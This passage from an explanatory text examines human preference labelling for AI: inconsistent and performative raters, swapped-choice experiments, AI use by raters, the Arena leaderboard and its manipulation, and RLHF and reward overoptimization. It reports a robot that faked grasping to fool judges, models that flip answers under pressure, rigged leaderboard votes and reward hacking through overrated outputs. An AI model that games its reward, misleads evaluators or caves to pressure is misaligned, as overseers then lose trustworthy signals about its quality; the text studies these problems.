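Both versions of the model assume that raters try to report what they think. Munir and colleagues argue that many do not. They describe "performative alignment", in which workers suppress their own views and guess what the client wants because of the threat of not being paid.

The evidence for this is thin. They make the claim about workers in the Global South, cite three studies from 2022 (one on low-income women doing online piecework), and give no figure for how often it happens. That may be enough to show that some workers do it, but not that paid raters in general do.

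Workers elsewhere do have this incentive, though. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), a study of survey-takers in the United States, admitted only people whose previous clients had approved more than 98% of their work. Someone with 100 completed jobs could have had at most one rejected. Anyone who needs such a record has good reason to avoid giving a client an unusual answer.

A rater who guesses what the client wants does little harm on the sum, since the client presumably wants 408. But on the joke, the rater would be reporting the reaction they expect from the client instead of their own, and the resulting agreement would look like a sign of quality.

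### Opinions made up on the spot

A rater may also have no opinion to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) starts from a finding political scientists have known since the 1960s. When the same people answered the same political question months apart, many gave answers that were close to random. They had no view but answered anyway, which researchers call a *non-attitude*. In other cases, people form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so different wording produces a different preference.

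Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both in the kind of data developers use for RLHF. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations with chatbots, they found 44 cases where one person scored identical replies to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One rater scored the same routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored an accurate answer about burying geocaches at 89 once and 15 another time.

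They classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One of the 14 concerned a chatbot that declined to say whether Kanye West is a good role model. One rater scored this same reply 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the next. Four other cases looked like carelessness or confusion about the task, and one like a genuine but unsettled view. These figures don't show how common the problem is, because the authors picked the cases for being inconsistent.

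*PluriHarms* (2026) is a better guide to frequency. In this dataset, 100 US-based raters scored English-language prompts for harm from 0 to 100. It contains three pairs of prompts that one researcher judged to ask for the same thing in different words. In 71% of cases a rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other, but in 17% they were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown.

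### Removing the inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that such answers are not random, so a large panel may not average them out. They compared how much each rater's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much random sets of that rater's scores varied. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13.2 points higher for harm on average than the other half. Removing the less consistent half reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

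The 18.6% figure needs some caution. An appendix describes a simulation with panels of five, in which 17 prompts changed verdict when only the steadier raters judged them, and 11 when only the less steady ones did. It doesn't explain how these counts relate to the percentage. Removing half the raters at random would also reverse some close verdicts. The 13-point gap is better evidence that the two halves really judge differently.

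It's less clear that the steadier half judges better. The measure compares scores for different prompts within a theme, so a rater who distinguishes carefully between mild and severe breaches of privacy could look less steady than one who marks them all as harmful. The raters it removes are also the more permissive ones. As with the expert on snakes, a method for finding bad raters may be finding people who disagree. The paper does not establish whether removing them would improve a reward model. It found that age, education, politics and other traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so organisers couldn't avoid the problem by recruiting a particular kind of person.

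### The swapped choices

If people do prefer one answer to another, we might expect them to notice when someone attributes the opposite preference to them. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this with 50 people recruited through Prolific, a platform for online studies. Each person compared 20 pairs of AI answers and picked the better one. For half of the pairs, a new page then showed a single answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. On four of these ten pages, the answer shown was the one the person had rejected.

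The participants explicitly objected to only 18 of these 200 swaps, so 91% went unreported. In 42 cases, they justified the swapped answer by citing features that only that answer had. One participant, asked why Lucifer is called the morning star, chose an answer linking the name to the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant praised the other answer, which confuses Lucifer with the planet itself, as specific and accurate.

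In another 69 cases, though, the reason matched the answer the participant had actually chosen. These people seem to have remembered their choice but did not mention the swap, perhaps because they assumed it was a glitch or didn't want to argue with the client. The remaining 71 reasons were too vague to classify ("Good response. I like it"). Because participants can notice a swap without reporting it, "91% unnoticed" overstates the result.

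The experiment shows that a rater's explanation can be a poor check on the label, since people will explain choices they never made. It doesn't show that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because the swap came after the choice, when an ordinary labelling job would already have recorded it. Wu argues that people who notice the swap but don't object corrupt the training data just the same, but nobody swaps the answers in ordinary labelling. A more direct sign of weak preferences is that participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when coin-flipping would give 50%.

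The sample is also small. Wu's 95% confidence interval for unreported swaps runs from 86.2% to 94.2%, but it is calculated as if the 200 trials were independent. They came from 50 people, and 11 of those people made all 18 objections. AI models classified the written reasons, though someone checked the classifications by hand.

AI judges had a different weakness. After fifteen models had chosen an answer, Wu falsely told them that they had preferred the other one. Nine of them almost always corrected this. But when Wu instead said that the other answer was much better and asked them to reconsider, the typical model changed its choice 91% of the time.

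### Corrupted labels and the reward model

Wu then tested how many bad labels it takes to spoil a reward model, using about 160,000 pairs of chatbot answers that Anthropic had published with human preferences. Wu swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the pairs and trained reward models of two sizes on the altered data.

| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy, smaller model |
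|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 17.4 points, to chance |

Accuracy here is the share of test pairs on which the model scores the human-preferred answer higher. It barely changed until the labels were nearly random, but the margin between the two scores shrank much faster. For the smaller model, the margin halved when Wu had swapped about 16% of the labels, and for the larger one, it halved at 33%.

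Suppose 90% of raters prefer answer A, and 20% of the labels are then swapped. A's share becomes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. A reward model would still rank A first, so accuracy is unaffected. But this type of model fits the difference in scores to the logarithm of the odds, so that difference falls by about half, from ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2 to ln(0.74/0.26) ≈ 1.05.

When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the narrowest margins, the smaller model's preference differed from that of a cleanly trained one on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when Wu swapped the 30% with the widest margins. This matters because raters' choices are probably least stable on close pairs, although Wu's evidence for that comes from the AI judges.

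Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, then scored the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. When half the training labels had been swapped, the model's picks scored no better than random ones. Yet the scores it gave its own picks rose steadily as the number of answers increased, so a developer watching only those scores would have thought the answers were improving. The swapped labels left no preferences to learn, and the model had come to give longer answers higher scores.

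The experiment shows that accuracy on held-out preferences is a poor way to detect bad labels. Wu chose the swap rates, so it doesn't show how many labels are bad in practice. The standard of comparison was another model of human approval, so the results also don't show whether the selected answers were correct.

### Raters who ask an AI

Some answers come from a language model instead of the rater. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that between a third and a half of the Mechanical Turk workers on a text-summarising task had used one. The rate now seems to depend heavily on the platform. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin gave a five-minute survey about drones and privacy to about 50 people each on Prolific and Mechanical Turk, and recorded their typing, pasting and switching between browser tabs. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk as having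 used AI for at least one written answer.

These are informed guesses, since nobody knew for certain who had used AI, and the method couldn't separate people who had a model write their answer from those who only used it to fix their grammar. All the participants had approval rates above 98%, so a high approval rate doesn't protect against AI use. Asking people not to use AI seemed to work on Prolific, where Xu and Malkin then flagged nobody. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced AI use but made the answers worse.

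Researchers who collect such data notice the problem less often than these figures suggest. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowds, 44 had seen answers they believed an AI had written, and six of those 44 had kept them in the data without special treatment. Nine of the 155 admitted to using AI to fill in parts of this survey.

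All of this concerns written answers. AI use may be harder to detect when raters choose between two responses, because a click leaves no prose to arouse suspicion. Raters may also be less tempted to use it, because clicking at random is even quicker. If three out of five raters paste the question into the same chatbot, the majority verdict is the chatbot's, even if all five worked independently.

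Whether it matters that a rater uses a chatbot depends on the question. A rater who checks 17 × 24 with a chatbot will probably give a better label than one who guesses. Velutharambath and colleagues are likewise less concerned about chatbot use in factual tasks than in studies of human judgement. A rater who asks a chatbot whether a joke is offensive has not given their own reaction. If the task is to judge a chatbot's answers, the organisers may be paying raters for another chatbot's opinion of those answers.

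### Publishing every label

A natural response is to publish all the labels instead of forcing them into one answer. Anyone could then see that the joke split the panel 6 to 4, and developers could train a model to predict that split or the reactions of a particular group. For questions about how people react, this is clearly better than a majority vote.

Publishing the distribution of raters' answers doesn't help with arithmetic. "Six in ten raters say that 17 × 24 is more than 400" may be an accurate report, but it doesn't make the product 60% likely to exceed 400. A model trained to reproduce that split would treat a certainty as an open question. If nine in ten raters had said no, the distribution would record their opinion just as accurately, even though they were wrong.

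Even as a record of opinion, the distribution is only as reliable as the answers in it. It would include answers from the rater who scored the same greeting 10, 50 and 100, the one who guessed what the client wanted, and the one who asked a chatbot. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly argue that methods that preserve disagreement rest on the assumption that raters have preferences to preserve.

Organisers can cheaply check whether each rater is consistent. The same authors suggest showing each rater 5–8% of the items a second time, with at least 20 others in between. In their example, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 job. Repeats would expose the person who scored the greeting three different ways. They wouldn't reveal that one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting, since each could be perfectly consistent. They also wouldn't catch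 a rater who firmly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, because that rater would give the same wrong answer both times.

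## Ranking chatbots by public vote

Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, invites anyone to compare two chatbots' answers and turns the votes into a ranking that AI companies use in their marketing. It began as an academic project in April 2023. The Decoder, in *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, reported that it was valued at $1.7 billion after a funding round in January 2026.

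A visitor types any question, and two models answer it side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so voters can't favour a famous model.

The paper that introduced the site, *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), makes a good case for this design. The questions in a fixed test can leak into a model's training data, and tests with an answer key leave out most of what people want from a chatbot. Visitors to the site write their own new questions. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes in over 100 languages. When the team sorted the questions into 600 topics, the largest accounted for only 1% of them. Voters also don't have to agree on what deserves seven out of ten, because they only compare two answers.

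Arena's founders argue that experts should not be the only judges. LMArena has pointed out that its voters are unpaid, judge answers to their own questions, and include specialists whom labelling firms could not hire. Someone who asks for a birthday poem for a friend is a better judge of the result than a professor of literature. But people often ask a chatbot a question because they don't know the answer, and they then have to vote on which of two unfamiliar answers is right.

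### From votes to scores

A model's share of wins would be a misleading score, because a mediocre model could win often against weak opponents. Arena instead uses the *Bradley-Terry model*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each chatbot one score, and the difference between two scores predicts how often one beats the other. If A leads B by d points, then

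P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

If A leads by 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, so A should win 1/1.56, or 64%, of the votes that pick a winner. A 20-point lead means 53%, and a 400-point lead means 91%.

A program finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. With those scores, the formula predicts each model's actual number of wins, counting a tie as half a win for each side. The formula also predicts results for pairs that voters have never compared. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C 76% of the time.

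Ranking chatbots by public vote works only if one number can describe a model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a critical audit of Arena, simulated a model that beat a rival 90% of the time on one kind of task and 20% on another. Which model scores higher depends on the mix of questions, and Arena's mix changes. Questions in Russian rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that Arena retired before such a change keeps a score based mostly on the old mix.

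### What the score estimates

The score estimates how often Arena's voters would prefer a model's answers to other models' answers, on questions the voters choose. Chiang and colleagues expected these voters to be mostly hobbyists and researchers, who may not want what a hospital or a law firm wants. Singh and colleagues note that in one released sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens were about *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer.

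Because the formula uses only differences, adding 100 points to every model's score would change none of its predictions, so a high score doesn't show that a model's answers are good, or even that voters were satisfied with them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found that satisfaction and ranking can change independently. They studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that stayed the same throughout. In the fourteen pairs that were compared often in both years, "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Yet in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend.

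The rise also appeared among repeat voters, whom the researchers identified by internet address. It persisted when they controlled for the language, content and difficulty of the questions, although they could not read the questions themselves. Voters may have come to expect more as better models appeared, or they may have learned to spot flaws they used to miss. The votes are consistent with both explanations. If voters learned to spot errors, their later verdicts are better evidence of correctness, but if they only came to expect more, the same answer could be acceptable in 2023 and "bad" in 2024 without being any less correct.

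### What voters miss

Chiang and colleagues checked the votes against more careful judgements. They asked graduate students at Berkeley to re-judge a random sample of battles between GPT-4-Turbo, then a leading model, and one of two weaker models. The students did not know which model wrote which answer, looked up the facts, and typically spent three to five minutes on each pair. The original voters agreed with the students 73% to 83% of the time, while the students agreed with each other 79% of the time for one opponent and 90% for the other. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of this gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

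Those percentages overstate the agreement, because GPT-4-Turbo won most of the battles. Voters favoured it over the weaker Llama-2-13B 81% of the time, and one of the students did so 89% of the time. Ignoring ties, two people choosing independently at those rates would agree on about 75% of the battles, and the voters and that student actually agreed on 73%. Agreement in the other comparisons with voters was 5 to 12 points above chance. The students' agreement with each other was not much better, at 4 and 11 points above chance.

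A single vote is therefore weak evidence about which answer is better, but many votes can still put two models in the right order. Voters and students both placed GPT-4-Turbo far ahead of Llama-2-13B. The voters' verdicts are equivalent to a lead of about 250 points on Arena's scale, and the students' verdicts to a lead of 330 to 370. Missed errors would make the voters' lead smaller, since they help the model that makes more of them.

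Confident wording is one reason people miss errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make chatbots answer the same kinds of request either assertively or cautiously. Paid raters marked the factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a subset of the answers themselves. The raters found fewer errors than the researchers did, especially in the assertive answers. They also marked more factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer.

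A separate group of raters scored each answer's overall quality, and these scores had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive the answer seemed. This doesn't prove that assertiveness raised the scores, because good answers may also sound more confident. In another part of the study, factual errors lowered the overall score much less than a refusal to answer did. The chatbots were from 2023, and the researchers concede that their error counts were not strictly unbiased. But the main finding is about human readers, who have probably changed less than chatbots since then.

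More recently, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in *Plausibility as Failure*, which asked people to evaluate anonymous chatbots over three rounds using detailed criteria. The evaluators often confused correctness with relevance, consistency and good support. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on fluent prose, clear structure and plausible-looking references, and accepted wrong answers that were well presented. References should make answers easier to check, but they can discourage checking if readers take their presence as proof.

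### Adjusting the score for style

Arena's own operators noticed that presentation influenced votes. In the post *Does style matter?* (August 2024), LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, asked why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. Part of the reason was the length of the responses and their use of markdown, the formatting codes that produce headings, bold text and lists. When the group adjusted for both, the ranking changed.

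The adjustment includes differences in style between the two answers as extra terms in the Bradley-Terry formula, and the program estimates their effect on votes together with the models' scores. Suppose two models are otherwise equal, but one writes longer answers and wins 60% of the votes between them. Without the adjustment, that model would appear to lead by about 70 points. The adjusted formula attributes this lead to length and gives the models equal scores. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, describes a later version that also accounts for emojis and emotional tone.

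Arena warns that this analysis is only observational. A cheerful answer may win because it is cheerful, or because models that write cheerfully also tend to give better answers, and the votes alone can't fully separate the two explanations. Similarly, a longer answer may contain padding or a step that the user needed. Adjusting for style can therefore remove some of the quality too, and it can't detect a false answer of ordinary length and tone.

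### Checking two million claims

In slides for a 2024 conference, Chiang and colleagues called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric". In July 2026 Arena began to measure errors directly. It said it was going beyond human satisfaction because people increasingly trust chatbots on subjects they don't know, and because AI models are increasingly better than people at checking facts.

The company took a random sample of about 170,000 battles and split the answers into individual claims. It kept only claims that were objective, unambiguous and possible to check on the web, such as "The current president of the US is 82 years old". This excluded opinions such as "the current president is doing a good job". AI agents with access to a search engine then estimated the probability that each remaining claim was true.

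| | Ordinary chat | Chat with web search |
|---|---|---|
| Claims checked | over 1.3 million | over 700,000 |
| Battles with a claim in at least one answer | 76% | 88% |
| Average claims per answer | 5 | nearly 10 |
| Claims found to be true | 87% | 89% |

Models that voters liked were only slightly more factual than the rest. Arena calls voter preference and factuality "largely orthogonal", meaning that a model's rank on one is a poor guide to its rank on the other. Most of the models with the highest preference scores dropped in the ranking when factuality counted for more. OpenAI's GPT models and SpaceXAI's Grok models tended to rise or stay level, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models tended to fall or stay level. Almost every developer's models had become more popular over time, but only OpenAI's had steadily become more factual too.

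This is strong evidence that a preference score can't stand in for a measure of factual accuracy. It doesn't show that voters ignore errors, because the comparison uses models' overall scores, not votes on individual answers. Voters might mark down every error they notice and still favour a model that makes many they don't notice. The two measures also reward different things. For example, a model that refuses to answer makes no false claims, but voters dislike it.

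Arena combines the two measures in an optional version of the ranking. For each battle, it averages the estimated probabilities of the claims in each answer. The answer with the higher average wins on factuality, and a wider gap counts as a clearer win. Arena then fits scores to both the votes and these factuality results, weighting the votes 75% and factuality 25%.

A simplified case with only two models shows the effect of giving factuality a 25% weight. If voters prefer the first model 60% of the time, the second overtakes it only by winning more than 80% of the factuality results, since the two tie at 80% (0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5). If voters prefer the first model only 52% of the time, the second needs just over 56%. The weight therefore matters most among closely matched models, as those at the top of the ranking often are. A clear favourite would rarely lose its lead unless it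 were much less accurate than its rivals.

If only one answer in a battle makes checkable claims, the battle counts as a factual tie when those claims are true on the whole, and that answer loses on factuality when they are false on the whole. If neither answer makes any, Arena leaves the battle out of the factuality score. An answer with no checkable claims can therefore never lose on factuality, and Arena relies on voters to vote against empty answers. This seems reasonable for a combined score, but it makes the factuality score a poor guide on its own.

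Averaging is a more serious weakness, because it counts every claim equally. Suppose the paragraph that names Sydney as Australia's capital also contains nine true claims about the city. It would average about 0.9, below the 1.0 for the one-word answer "Canberra". But a longer answer that correctly names Canberra, adds three true details and gets one date wrong would average 0.8, so the Sydney paragraph would rank above it on factuality despite giving the wrong answer to the question.

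Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* defines factuality as agreement with verifiable information from credible sources on the internet. This still relies on human judgement, but a credible source is far better evidence than a voter's impression because its author may have measured or looked up what it reports. Sources can still be wrong. An agent that relied on the usual published figure for Galton's ox would probably have marked the correct weight as false.

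Human judgement also enters through calibration. Arena adjusts the agents' raw probabilities to fit a set of claims it has already verified as true or false, so that about nine in ten of the claims rated 90% likely should be true. If the annotations of those claims rely on the same mistaken sources as the agents, calibration won't reveal the error. The method also doesn't cover claims that can't be checked on the web, such as a new, unpublished result.

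Arena describes the checking as "very pedantic" and says a helpful answer that is 90% true is usually better than a nearly empty one that is entirely true. That is a fair reason not to rank models by factuality alone. But choosing 25% is also a judgement about how much accuracy is worth, and a patient asking about drug doses might want a much higher figure.

### How few votes decide first place

The ranking can be fragile even as a measure of preference. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two was enough. The leader and runner-up were both preview versions of GPT-4.

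In both decisive votes, someone preferred a much weaker model's answer to that of one of the GPT-4 versions. One question was about packaging Python code and the other about programming projects to put on a CV. Such upsets have an unusually large effect on the scores. When the formula gives a model a 91% chance of winning, a loss leaves it 0.91 of a win below the prediction, while a win puts it only 0.09 above. The voters may have clicked the wrong button or had good reasons that the vote didn't record.

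| Ranking | Votes or games removed to change the leader | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, general chat | 2 | 57,477 |
| Arena, questions about images | 28 | 29,845 |
| Arena, web search | 61 | 24,469 |
| NBA basketball | 17 | 109,892 |
| MT-bench, skilled raters | 92 | 3,355 |

The basketball figure puts the others in proportion, since it shows that the best NBA teams are very close, not that NBA results are meaningless. When Huang and colleagues left out every battle involving the runner-up, they had to remove 38 votes instead of two to change the leader. Their method also searches for the votes whose removal would most affect the ranking, so losing two at random would almost never matter. The result is a good reason not to read anything into a narrow lead, but it doesn't cast doubt on a gap of 200 points.

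MT-bench was the most robust of the chatbot rankings. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because its 80 questions were carefully written and its raters were more skilled. It also compared only six models, which may have differed more in quality.

Careless and dishonest votes can also distort the ranking. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, replaced 10% of the votes in an Arena dataset with random ones and followed three models. Two moved five places and the third did not move. When 10% of the votes instead came from someone promoting one of the three, that model rose by at least four places. Nobody knows what share of real votes is careless, and an attacker would struggle to supply a tenth of all votes on a busy site. But Huang and colleagues cite other work in which a few hundred rigged votes out of 1.7 million changed the top of the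 ranking.

Hiding the models' names offers limited protection against such an attack. A developer can test whether its own model would probably have chosen each word of an answer, and Zhao and colleagues recognised over 90% of their target models' answers this way. They also got 100 automated questions past Arena's bot checks in October 2024, and voted "tie" to avoid distorting the ranking. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) describes work with Arena on defences, and recommends that sites verify voters' identities and limit how often they can vote.

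Careless voters are hard to filter out by looking for people who disagree with the rest, because careful voters can disagree too. Zhao and colleagues gave four committed computer science students unlimited time to judge answers to open questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students' agreement was low on every criterion and sometimes worse than chance.

### Private tests and Llama 4

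Developers can also raise their scores by testing several unreleased versions of a model at once and publishing only the result they prefer. Singh and colleagues found that Arena let some companies do this. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released its Llama 4 models in spring 2025.

Picking the best of many results inflates a score even if all the versions are identical, because the winner was probably lucky. If random error typically moves a score by 10 points, the best of 27 identical versions will look about 20 points better than it is. Singh and colleagues tested this on a small scale by entering the same model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Most of the audit's team worked at Cohere, which had its own models on Arena, and they began the study after suspecting that Arena showed those models to voters too rarely.

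LMArena correctly replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores were within each other's margin of error. It said that any developer could run private tests, under a policy it had published in March 2024. It also estimated that choosing the best of 50 versions adds only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this advantage disappears as new votes come in. If a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, LMArena would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived.

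LMArena has the stronger statistical argument, because new votes remove the luck. But private testing also selects the version that Arena's voters like best, and new votes don't change that. LMArena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best model, but that is true only if "best" means "preferred by these voters". A developer choosing among 27 versions could easily pick the most assertive one or the one with the most attractive formatting.

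Developers can also train models on the questions and votes they collect from Arena. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples coming from Arena battles. On a set of 500 difficult Arena questions, the copies beat the same rival model 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time, respectively. Scores on MMLU, a broad test with an answer key, fell slightly, from 66.5% with no Arena data to 64.4% with 30% and 65.9% with 70%. LMArena objected that an AI model had judged the answers to the Arena questions, so the gain might not carry over to human votes. The experiment still suggests that a model can get much better at what Arena rewards without knowing any more.

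Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that it had tuned specifically for human preference and that differed from the version it released. In an April 2025 statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena changed its rules, published more than 2,000 of the battles and added the released version to the ranking. Even if every vote was honest and the experimental version's score accurately measured how much voters liked it, the score could still have misled anyone who downloaded Llama 4 because of it.

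## Training a model to win human approval

Meta took an ordinary procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), unusually far when it tuned a version of Llama 4 to please voters. Researchers first tried RLHF on simulated robots, where it worked well but also failed in an instructive way.

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of short video clips and asked which one came closer to the desired behaviour. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true score. OpenAI's accompanying blog post, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 judgements, which took a person less than an hour. The researchers spent two hours writing a scoring formula for the same trick and got a less elegant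 flip. A backflip is a good task for human judges because it is easy to recognise but hard to define.

Another robot, which was supposed to grasp objects, learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The people judging the video approved. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges estimate depth.

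Anyone watching from that camera would have made the same error, because the robot appeared to grasp the object. Training made whatever the judges preferred more likely, and a fake grasp looked as good as a real one from that angle, so the robot could mislead them without intending to.

### From comparisons to a trained chatbot

OpenAI applied the method to a general-purpose language model in InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps, for which they hired about 40 contractors:

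1. The contractors wrote good answers to some of about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained its model GPT-3 to imitate these demonstrations.
2. On about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings.
3. The main model answered about 31,000 prompts without any human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and a training algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely.

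A ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons between pairs. For each pair, the reward model's loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

loss = −log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer)).

Here r is the reward model's score, and σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)) turns a difference in scores into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry formula that Arena uses. If the reward model scores the preferred answer one point higher, it assigns that choice a probability of 73%, and the loss is 0.31. If it scores that answer one point lower, the loss is 1.31. The formula doesn't include whether the contractor was right, so a mistaken preference affects the reward model as much as a correct one.

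In the third step, training tries to maximise the average of

r(answer) − β × log(P_new(answer) / P_start(answer)).

P_new is the probability that the model now gives this answer, and P_start is the probability that it would have given it at the start of the step. The average of the logarithm is the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the model has drifted from its starting point, and β sets how strongly the model is penalised for drifting. Ziegler and colleagues had used the same penalty in 2019. It is meant to keep the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is reliable. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) warns that a model that learns too much from its reward can end up writing nonsense.

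In the formula's exact solution, the ideal trained model multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose that before training, a model asked for the capital of Australia answers "Canberra" 80% of the time and gives the paragraph about Sydney the other 20%. If raters prefer the paragraph by three votes to two, a reward model that fits their votes scores the paragraph ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 points higher than "Canberra".

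| Price of drifting (β) | Share of Sydney answers after training |
|---|---|
| Before training | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 0.2 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 94% |

With a low enough β, RLHF therefore turns the raters' 60–40 split into a nearly certain answer instead of reproducing it. The votes are the same in every row, and the developer's choice of β determines how strongly the model favors the majority's answer.

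Approval and accuracy can still rise together under RLHF, especially when raters can check the outputs. In 85% of comparisons, raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to GPT-3's. The InstructGPT models also made up facts less often than GPT-3 on tasks that supplied the text they were meant to use.

While collecting training data, Ouyang and colleagues gave priority to helpfulness, but in the final evaluations they told the contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". The two sets of labels therefore recorded human approval based on different priorities.

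### Why selection favours rating errors

Suppose a team generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest rating. Each rating is the answer's true quality plus an error, which is positive if the rater overrates the answer. For simplicity, let quality and error be independent, each normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points.

For an answer picked at random, the expected error is zero. For an answer with a rating of R, it is

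R × (variance of error) / (variance of quality + variance of error) = R/2.

The best-rated of 100 answers will have an average rating of about 35, of which about 18 points are quality and 18 are error. Someone who could see quality directly would have picked an answer with about 25 points of quality. With 10,000 answers, the winner's rating rises to about 54, and half of that is still error. The error grows because picking the highest rating favours answers that the raters happened to overrate, even though the raters are as accurate as before.

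*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) describes the general rule that choosing the highest-rated answer selects for both quality and rating error, in proportion to their variances. If the error had three times the variance of quality, it would account for three quarters of the highest-rated answer's expected rating. Stronger selection would still produce better answers, but they would never be as good as their ratings suggest.

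Gao and colleagues' experiments did not follow this pattern. They used a fixed reward model in place of human raters and trained other reward models to imitate it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) recounts that the score from the fixed model rose at first as the main model drifted from its starting point, then declined. Something besides independent, normally distributed noise must have been involved.

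Very large rating errors may be more common than a normal distribution would imply. Consider an answer rated 80 points above average. If errors are normally distributed, a combination of 40 points of quality and 40 of error is about nine million times more common than average quality with 80 points of error. But if an 80-point error is only 16 times rarer than a 40-point one, average quality with an 80-point error is nearly 200 times more common than the even split. The highest ratings then go mostly to ordinary answers that raters have greatly overrated, and selecting more strictly increases the share of these answers.

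The penalty for drifting from the starting model doesn't necessarily help. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if errors in the reward have *heavy tails*, a model can earn an arbitrarily high average reward while remaining almost identical to the starting model and no better in quality. It does this by occasionally giving an enormously overrated answer and otherwise behaving normally. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the errors are independent of quality and have light tails, relaxing the penalty lets quality rise without limit under the paper's assumptions.

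Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two publicly available reward models by scoring tens of thousands of texts and searching for texts with unusually high scores. The results mostly suggested light tails. This is reassuring about those two models, though the test examined the scores and not the errors in them.

The authors also doubt that rating errors are independent of quality in practice, which may be the more serious problem. If the errors are independent, choosing the top-rated answer may be no better on average than choosing at random, but it can't be worse. It can be worse if the same feature raises an answer's rating and lowers its quality. Wen and colleagues, discussing earlier work, note that a confident tone raises ratings. It would also lower quality if the answer dropped a warning to sound more confident.

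Whether raters can detect an error depends on whether it comes from the reward model or from their own judgement. If a reward model gives a high score to gibberish, raters will spot the problem as soon as they read the output. But if it has correctly learned that raters accept a certain kind of false answer, they will approve of the trained model too, and their ratings won't show the error.

### Approval without correctness

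Wen and colleagues tried to measure this second kind of failure with real people. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all the problem's tests, 34 on average.

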